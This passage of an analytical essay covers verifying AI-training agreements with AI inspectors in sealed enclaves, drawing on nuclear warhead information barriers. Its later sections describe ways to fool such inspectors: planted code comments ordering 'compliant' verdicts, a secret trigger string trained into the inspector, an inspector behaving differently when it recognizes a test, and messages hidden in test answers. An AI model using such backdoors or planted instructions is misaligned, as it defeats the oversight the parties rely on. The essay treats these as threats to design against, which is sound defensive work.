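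The debates involved no hidden files, but these judges still couldn't confirm most of what the debaters told them. A government that receives two opposing reports about a rival's code, with no verified quotations, would be in a similar or worse position, since the judges could at least use their general knowledge.

The parties could keep the debate inside the enclave, where an AI judge could read it and see all the evidence, and release only the verdict. Whether a debate would improve the judge's verdict depends heavily on the model. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the small model Gemma 3 4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%.

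*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) further supports using AI judges that can see both the problem and the proposed answer. It also cites earlier research on four oversight games, in which a weaker overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger. Debate did best of the four, but its success rate also fell. An agreement that lets the inspector improve should therefore let the judge improve too.

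### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check, a quality known as legibility. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) did this for solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and found a tension between making solutions legible and making them correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes using two models to avoid losing accuracy. One learns only to solve problems correctly, and the other learns to rewrite those solutions in a form that others can check, without changing the answers.

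A reader can check every step of a solution to a mathematics problem because the solution contains its own evidence. In a legible inspection report, the reader could check only the step from the facts to the verdict. For everything else, clearer prose about hidden code might make the report easier to believe without making it easier to check. Legibility would be much more useful in a sealed log, because a programmer with access to the code might one day have to compare the log with the files. Kim and Lee's split would suit such a log, because the inspector could concentrate on finding violations while a second model wrote them up.

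### Which reasons are worth their bits

The most useful reasons let the inspecting party do something other than decide whether the report sounds right. Most of them are short:

| Reason | What the inspecting party can do with it | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of 12 clauses the finding concerns | Compare the finding with the text of the rule | 3.6 bits |
| How many training runs the inspector examined, from 0 to 1,023 | Compare the number with the company's declaration | 10 bits |
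| Which of a million computing jobs shows the violation | Ask for a second inspection of that job | 20 bits |
| The best reason for doubt, from a list of 16 | Ask a follow-up question | 4 bits |
| One verified line of code | Read part of the evidence | 23 bits, plus the line's contents |
| A 500-word account | Look for contradictions and gaps | About 11,400 bits |

The first four items together need about 38 bits and can go in a fixed form. The pointer to a computing job is probably the most valuable, because a second inspector with access can use it to check the finding, even though the inspecting party can't. The pointer helps only when the verdict is a violation. For a "compliant" verdict, the number of runs examined is more useful.

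The results for arguments on both sides support including a reason for doubt. *Show me the evidence* (2026) adds that explanations of a system's uncertainty may help people notice inconsistencies and rely on it less when it is wrong. The experiments used full sentences, though, so a single entry from a list may help less.

In a serious dispute, a line of verified code would be worth releasing if the company could first confirm that the line contained no important secret. The 500-word account is the least worthwhile option because it would mostly make readers who cannot see the files more confident in the inspector's finding, whether or not the finding was right.

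The short reasons would not reveal that the scoring model may have had instructions to ignore the written reasoning. The account could, but somebody has to read the inspector's argument to notice. A second model inside the enclave could read it, look for gaps, and respond by choosing a follow-up question from a list that both parties had signed. Since a weak AI judge can be talked out of a correct answer, the parties should first test this model on arguments with known gaps.

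## Whether a verdict without reasons can be trusted

If an explanation mostly makes readers more confident, trust in a verdict needs another basis. Nuclear weapons engineers have worked on this problem since the 1980s. A treaty that limits warheads, and not just the missiles that carry them, needs a way to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead. Otherwise a state could dismantle fakes and hide the real ones. But the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals how it is built, which a rival could use to prepare countermeasures. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of such leaks had kept these measurements from being used in practice for more than fifty years.

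### What a nuclear information barrier has to do

An information barrier is equipment that measures secret properties of an object and shows only a pass or fail signal. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) sets out two requirements for it. The host, meaning the state that owns the object, must be sure no secret data can get out. The inspectors must be sure the signal is accurate and genuine, even though they never see the measurement behind it.

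The host mainly wants its real warheads to pass, while the inspectors mainly want fakes to fail. MacArthur and colleagues thought it essential that everyone agree on one set of acceptable error rates.

They also described a problem with maintenance. Both sides can open and test the equipment before an inspection. But once it has measured a real warhead, its detector and processor may hold secret data, so the host keeps the inspectors away from them even after the warhead is gone.

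An AI inspector has an advantage here because software is easy to copy. The parties can keep a copy of the model that has never been given secret information, use its fingerprint to confirm that the same model ran in the enclave, and test the copy for as long as they like. The nuclear engineers' problem remains only for the chip that ran the inspection.

### The Trusted Radiation Identification System

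Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built one of the best-known barriers. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes how the barrier compares an object's gamma rays with a template, a stored measurement of an object of the same type. The barrier sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy bands and passes the object if they differ from the template by no more than an agreed amount.

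To protect the host, the system has two computers separated by a steel plate. One handles the secret measurement, and the other runs a hand-held device with a small keypad and a four-line display. During a measurement, the computers can exchange only whole numbers, each of which stands for a message or command fixed in advance. The filter that reduces an AI inspector's form to a row of list positions works on the same principle.

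Convincing the inspectors takes more effort. The host supplies the equipment because protecting secrets takes priority, so the inspectors must check that nobody has altered it. An inspector types in a number, and each computer combines it with its own software to compute a hash. The hashes must match those from an identical machine with software known to be correct. A scanner then spends about ten minutes examining the steel case's welds, which have random crystal patterns as distinctive as a fingerprint. Both sides also contribute random numbers to the key that signs the template, so neither can work out the key alone.

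These checks can show that the right software is in a box that nobody has opened, but they provide much less evidence about whether the chips in the box do what their designs specify.

### What Russian visitors and Norwegian inspectors could confirm

On August 16, 2000, Russian officials watched American scientists test a different barrier on the core of a nuclear weapon at Los Alamos. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the equipment checked six properties, including the plutonium's age and whether its mass was above a threshold. The scientists first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the data visible. They then switched to secure mode, measured the weapon core, and remeasured whichever sample the Russians chose.

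The visitors therefore saw correct answers before and after the one they couldn't check. But a machine with a hidden switch could have produced the same sequence. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) points out that the Russians had no way to authenticate the equipment (confirm that it worked as described and had no hidden functions). According to *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a Russian weapons laboratory later evaluated Sandia's secure processor and began developing its own.

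Britain and Norway designed a barrier together. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that the device passes an object if its ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. The team tested it on plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and on internationally recognized samples in 2014, and used the results to estimate how often it would wrongly pass or fail an object in a laboratory. But the team called the device a research tool and said several factors would make it challenging to use in a real inspection. A laboratory error rate doesn't establish how far inspectors could trust a pass for an unknown object in a building the host controls.

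In a 2010 exercise, British staff played a nuclear state called Torland and Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts wouldn't explain how the warhead container was built or hand over plans of the building, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether Torland could fool a radiation detector there. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012) reports that the inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. The host had also supplied the seals for the containers, and letting the inspectors pick among them at random only partly made up for that.

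From this work, Norway and the United Kingdom drew a distinction between trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, and confidence, which is a judgment based on evidence. Two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would notice cheating. A good inspection system has to produce that confidence however little the states trust each other.

Specialists disagreed about whether inspectors could ever trust an information barrier's results. Fuller, in *Verification on the Road to Zero*, called authentication the major unresolved issue but thought that experts in several countries were taking similar approaches to it. Johnston and Warner, who break into security devices for a living, were more pessimistic in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*. They expected engineers to succeed in making barriers reliable and leakproof, but wrote that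 the problem of making the results believable to inspectors when the host builds and runs the device "may not be solvable".

The record so far supports the pessimists. In 2020, Glaser and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier. Engineers have since kept trying to make authentication easier. For example, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes a design that builds on Sandia's separation of secret and open computers.

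### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Some physicists concluded that a secret is safest if no machine ever records it. A paper by Philippe, Glaser and others in INMM's workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) explains that they worried about electronics because a manufacturer can alter a chip in ways too small for inspectors to detect. The alteration may have no effect until something triggers it during the inspection, and the inspectors can't examine the chip afterwards.

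The paper illustrates the alternative with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, X, without revealing X. She prepares two buckets and says that each contains 100 − X marbles. Bob decides at random which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in each and learns nothing about X. If the cups differ, he has at least a 50% chance of finding a wrong total. After five rounds, a cheating Alice would have at most a 3% chance of going undetected.

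Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, did this with neutrons and tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. The host prepares each tube with bubbles that complement the image of a genuine warhead, and the inspector assigns the sets of tubes to the objects at random. Neutrons then pass through each object into its tubes. If the object is genuine, every tube ends up with about the same number of bubbles as it would with no object in the way.

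In the experiment, an arrangement of aluminum and steel cubes stood in for the warhead. The physicists easily detected three altered arrangements. A fourth, in which one aluminum cube replaced a steel one, produced a pattern that would arise by chance 1.3% of the time. For differences that small, the physicists recommended a stricter test or more repetitions.

The method gives hosts an unusual incentive to be honest. An honest host normally reveals nothing, but a host that presents a fake may expose part of its design through the uneven bubbles. Unfortunately, an honest host that mixes up its tubes may also expose part of its design.

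*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later system that hides the secret behind a filter that the neutrons also pass through. In another, Glaser and colleagues store the template on a punched card and read it with a processor designed in the 1970s, whose simplicity makes hidden functions easier to rule out. Yet *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* says that, after decades of research, nobody has fully worked out an optimal procedure.

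These methods would be hard to adapt to AI agreements because they check whether a warhead matches one known to be real, such as one that inspectors pick from a deployed missile. An agreement about AI training has no reference company that every other company must match, so someone still has to decide whether unfamiliar code breaks a rule.

### What error rates say about a verdict

A reader can also judge an inspector by its record. *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, by Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, applies this idea to information barriers, measuring a barrier by how much each signal should change what the inspectors believe. To calculate this, the parties need to know how often the barrier gives each signal for each kind of object, which they can learn by testing it on objects that aren't secret.

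For an AI inspector, two numbers matter most. The detection rate is the share of violations that it reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant companies that it wrongly accuses. Suppose the detection rate is 90%, the false-alarm rate is 2%, and 5% of inspections involve a real violation. In 1,000 inspections, the results would on average look like this:

| | Verdict "violation" | Verdict "compliant" | Total |
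| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real violation | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No violation | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Of the 64 "violation" verdicts, 45 are right, so a company that receives one has a 70% chance of being in violation. Of the 936 "compliant" verdicts, five are wrong, so a "compliant" verdict lowers the chance of a violation from 5% to about 0.5%. The inspector's "compliant" verdicts are therefore much more reliable than its "violation" verdicts. A 70% chance is a good reason to start an appeal or look further, but not to leave a treaty.

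Reducing false alarms would help most. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would increase the share of "violation" verdicts that are correct from 70% to 90%, while raising the detection rate to 99% would increase it only to 72%.

The meaning of a verdict also depends on what the reader believed beforehand:

| Chance of a violation before the inspection | After "violation" | After "compliant" |
| --- | --- | --- |
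| 1% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 70% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 92% | 2.5% |

A suspicious rival that thought a violation was 20% likely before the verdict will regard a verdict of violation as close to proof. An ally that thought it was 1% likely, and has to decide whether to join in sanctions, will think the accusation is probably false. Both are reasoning correctly. Measured error rates can't make them agree, but each can use them to work out how much the verdict should change its estimate.

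An inspector can make its error rates look better by answering "unsure" whenever a case is difficult, so the parties also have to measure how often it gives that answer. Suppose it answers "unsure" for 30% of violations and 3% of compliant companies. If the chance of a violation is again 5% before the inspection, an "unsure" answer would raise it to 34%. An inspecting party that ignored "unsure" answers would lose useful evidence, and a company could then benefit from making its code confusing.

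### Known-answer tests

The parties can measure these rates by testing the inspector on cases where the correct verdict is already known. The plutonium samples at Los Alamos served this purpose. For the question about training against written reasoning, a compliant case could be a real training codebase that experts from both sides have searched thoroughly. A violation could be the same codebase after a programmer has added a penalty on that reasoning.

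If the inspector examines 300 compliant cases and raises no false alarm, the parties can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of getting through 300 independent cases without a false alarm would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a rate below 0.1%, the inspector would need to examine about 3,000 compliant cases without a false alarm.

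Detection has to be tested separately. If the inspector catches 90 of 100 added violations, its true detection rate on such cases is probably between 82% and 95%. Suppose the chance of a violation before the inspection is 5%, and take the pessimistic end of each range, 82% detection and 1% false alarms. A "violation" verdict would then be right 81% of the time, and a "compliant" verdict would leave a 0.9% chance of a violation. A few hundred good test cases are therefore enough to make a verdict informative, if the real inspections resemble the tests.

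The tests could become a way to leak secrets. If the inspector took 300 tests after reading the company's files and still remembered them, it could hide a message of up to 600 bits in its answers, nearly enough for the list of forty training settings. The simplest precaution is to test a copy of the inspector that has never seen the files. If the tests have to run alongside the real inspection, the exit program could release only the number of mistakes, which can carry at most 8.2 bits for 300 tests, or only whether the inspector passed.

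### Why a good test record may not carry over

The rule of three assumes that real cases come from the same population as the test cases. This is less likely to hold for AI inspections than for plutonium measurements, because a company that breaks the rules chooses what its files look like. It could spread a penalty over several programs with innocent names, or test planted instructions on its own copy of a public model until one works.

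Suppose half of all violators know a trick that always fools the inspector, and the inspector catches 90% of the rest. The true detection rate is then 45%. With a 2% false alarm rate and a 5% chance of a violation before inspection, a "compliant" verdict would leave a 2.9% chance of a violation, more than five times the chance estimated from the tests. A "violation" verdict would be right only 54% of the time. The inspector would also catch mostly careless violators, though the agreement exists mainly to stop the more careful ones.

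The inspector may behave differently in a test than in a real inspection. Somebody could train it to answer "compliant" whenever the files contain a certain string of characters, and to answer honestly otherwise. If the string is 128 random bits, nobody will find it by trying strings, and the inspector could pass a million tests. Even without such training, a capable model might notice that a test codebase looks artificial and inspect it more or less carefully than a real one.

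An AI inspector can also repeat its errors. In the neutron experiment, much of the error is random noise, and Philippe and colleagues can reduce that noise as far as they like by repeating the measurement. An AI inspector's answers vary somewhat between runs, as they did in Agentic Witnessing, but a model that misinterprets a line of code will often make the same mistake every time. Four quarterly "compliant" verdicts on the same code may therefore provide little more evidence of compliance than one.

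### Secret tests and planted violations

Keeping the test cases secret makes it harder for a company to prepare for them. The inspecting party could write its own cases, hash them together with the correct answers, and give the company only the hash until the tests are over. The company couldn't tune its files or the inspector to those cases, and the inspecting party couldn't change an answer later. If the cases are real codebases and arrive in the same format and at the same times as real inspections, the inspector will also be less likely to recognize them as tests.

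A stronger test would use the company's own files. Programmers sometimes add bugs on purpose to see whether their tests catch them. Similarly, a program approved by both sides could make 20 copies of the company's code inside the enclave, add a forbidden penalty at a random place in each, and give each copy to a new inspector. If the inspectors caught all 20, we could be 95% confident that the detection rate for such penalties in this company's code is above 86%. Releasing the number caught would reveal at most 4.4 more bits of information.

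This would expose the crudest tricks. If a cheater added a code comment instructing the inspectors to call everything compliant, they would miss the planted penalties too. The same would happen with a secret string that switches their verdict to "compliant", if the string is still in the copies. A more careful cheater would write a comment that excuses only the real penalty, such as a claim that one program is an old experiment that nobody runs. The inspectors would then catch all 20 planted penalties but still miss the real one.

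Planted violations also can't show how often the inspector raises false alarms, because if it reports a violation in the original files, nobody knows yet whether that violation is real.

### Inspectors from several countries

The parties could also use several inspectors, such as the suggested five models from five countries, and release the majority's verdict. Suppose each model detects 90% of violations and raises false alarms in 2% of compliant cases. If their errors are independent, a majority of the five will detect 99.1% of violations and raise false alarms in fewer than one in 10,000 compliant cases.

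Independence is a lot to ask. Models from different countries learn from much of the same public text and code, and here they would all read the same misleading file. Suppose that half of each model's errors are shared, so that all five miss the same 5% of violations and all five wrongly accuse the same 1% of compliant companies. With a 5% chance of a violation beforehand, the results would be:

| Inspectors | Detection | False alarms | "Violation" is right | Chance of a violation after "compliant" |
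| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 90% | 2% | 70% | 0.5% |
| Five, independent errors | 99.1% | 0.008% | 99.9% | 0.05% |
| Five, half of errors shared | 94.9% | 1.0% | 83% | 0.3% |

Voting still helps when inspectors share errors, but far less than it would if their errors were independent. The parties can use known-answer tests to measure how much the errors overlap. If two models each miss 10% of 1,000 planted violations and their errors are independent, both should miss about ten of the same violations. If they both miss the same fifty, the second model catches only fifty of the violations the first one missed, instead of about ninety.

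The group's accuracy also depends on its voting rule. If the models' errors are independent, requiring all five to agree on an accusation would make false alarms almost impossible, but the group would catch only 59% of violations. If one accusation were enough, the group would catch nearly all violations but wrongly accuse almost 10% of compliant companies. The inspected party would prefer the first rule and the inspecting party the second, just as the host and the inspectors of a warhead want different kinds of accuracy. A majority vote is a reasonable compromise.

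How well a majority protects against tampering depends on which countries are chosen. If three of the five depend on the United States for their security, China would have good reason to see them as a single inspector holding a majority of the votes. Norway and the United Kingdom expect other countries to have more confidence in a process that many states helped develop than in one that two states designed alone. That is probably true of AI as well, but other countries' confidence matters only once the two rivals have accepted the process.

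### Joint review of the model and its code

MacArthur and colleagues wanted every party to review and accept a barrier's source code, and wanted its custom programs to be small, simple and few. Britain and Norway wrote their barrier's software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in instructions much closer to what the processor executes, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate.

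The programs around an AI inspector could meet this standard, but the model itself couldn't, because engineers can't predict its behavior from its weights. Reviewing the model's training records would help rule out deliberate tampering, if both sides believed the records. The records would be easier to believe if the two sides had trained the model together, each checking the data the other supplied. Joint training would be expensive, though, and might produce a weaker inspector than the best available model.

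Review creates a risk in nuclear inspections that would also apply to AI inspectors. According to the 2014 workshop paper, nothing stops a host from secretly studying the jointly designed equipment for weaknesses, even after the joint work has ended. A dishonest reviewer of an AI inspector would likewise learn everything an honest one does.

Johnston and Warner recommend having people who enjoy breaking things examine a design before it is finished. They list 25 warning signs of security that only looks effective, such as great pride in a device that no one with a hacker's mindset has examined, and judge that 17 of them apply or probably will apply to work on information barriers. The list is based on their own experience rather than measurement, but the advice is sound. For an AI inspector, each side could employ a team to hide violations in realistic code and pay the team for each one the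 inspector misses. Catching 90% of those violations would be much stronger evidence that the inspector is reliable than catching 90% of the violations in ordinary test cases.

Even so, it would probably be too high, because a state that plans to cheat has a strong reason to keep its best method out of the contest.

### Plutonium ratios and company intentions

The question is easier for a nuclear barrier. The ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is a property of the metal and doesn't depend on what the host calls the object. Physicists also understand the noise in the measurement well enough to calculate error rates. In the design by Glaser and colleagues, a genuine object would fail an agreed threshold about once in 1,000 measurements, before allowing for differences between warheads of the same type. Even with this advantage, engineers couldn't convince inspectors that a host's device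 reported the number it had actually measured.

An AI inspector has to interpret what people wrote. To decide whether a company trained a model against its written reasoning, the inspector may have to work out what a variable stands for, whether anybody used a certain program, and whether a penalty on length counts as doing so. Some rules would also depend on intent, such as a ban on experiments meant to make models harder to oversee. The same code could be used in a banned experiment or a permitted safety test.

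The parties can answer part of such a question with a measurement. If the inspector finds the program that computes a reward, a short script could feed that program pairs of examples with the same answer but different written reasoning. If the reward changes, it depends on the reasoning, regardless of the comments in the code. To test whether a penalty applies only to length, the script could change the words while keeping the number of tokens the same. Engineers on both sides can read the script, and an instruction planted in a comment has no effect on it.

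A changed reward would be strong evidence of a violation if the company really used the program in training. An unchanged reward would be weaker evidence of compliance, because the penalty might respond only to words that the script didn't try. The script also can't find a reward program that the inspector overlooked, or explain why the company wrote one. For both, the inspecting party would still rely on the model's judgment and its record in tests.
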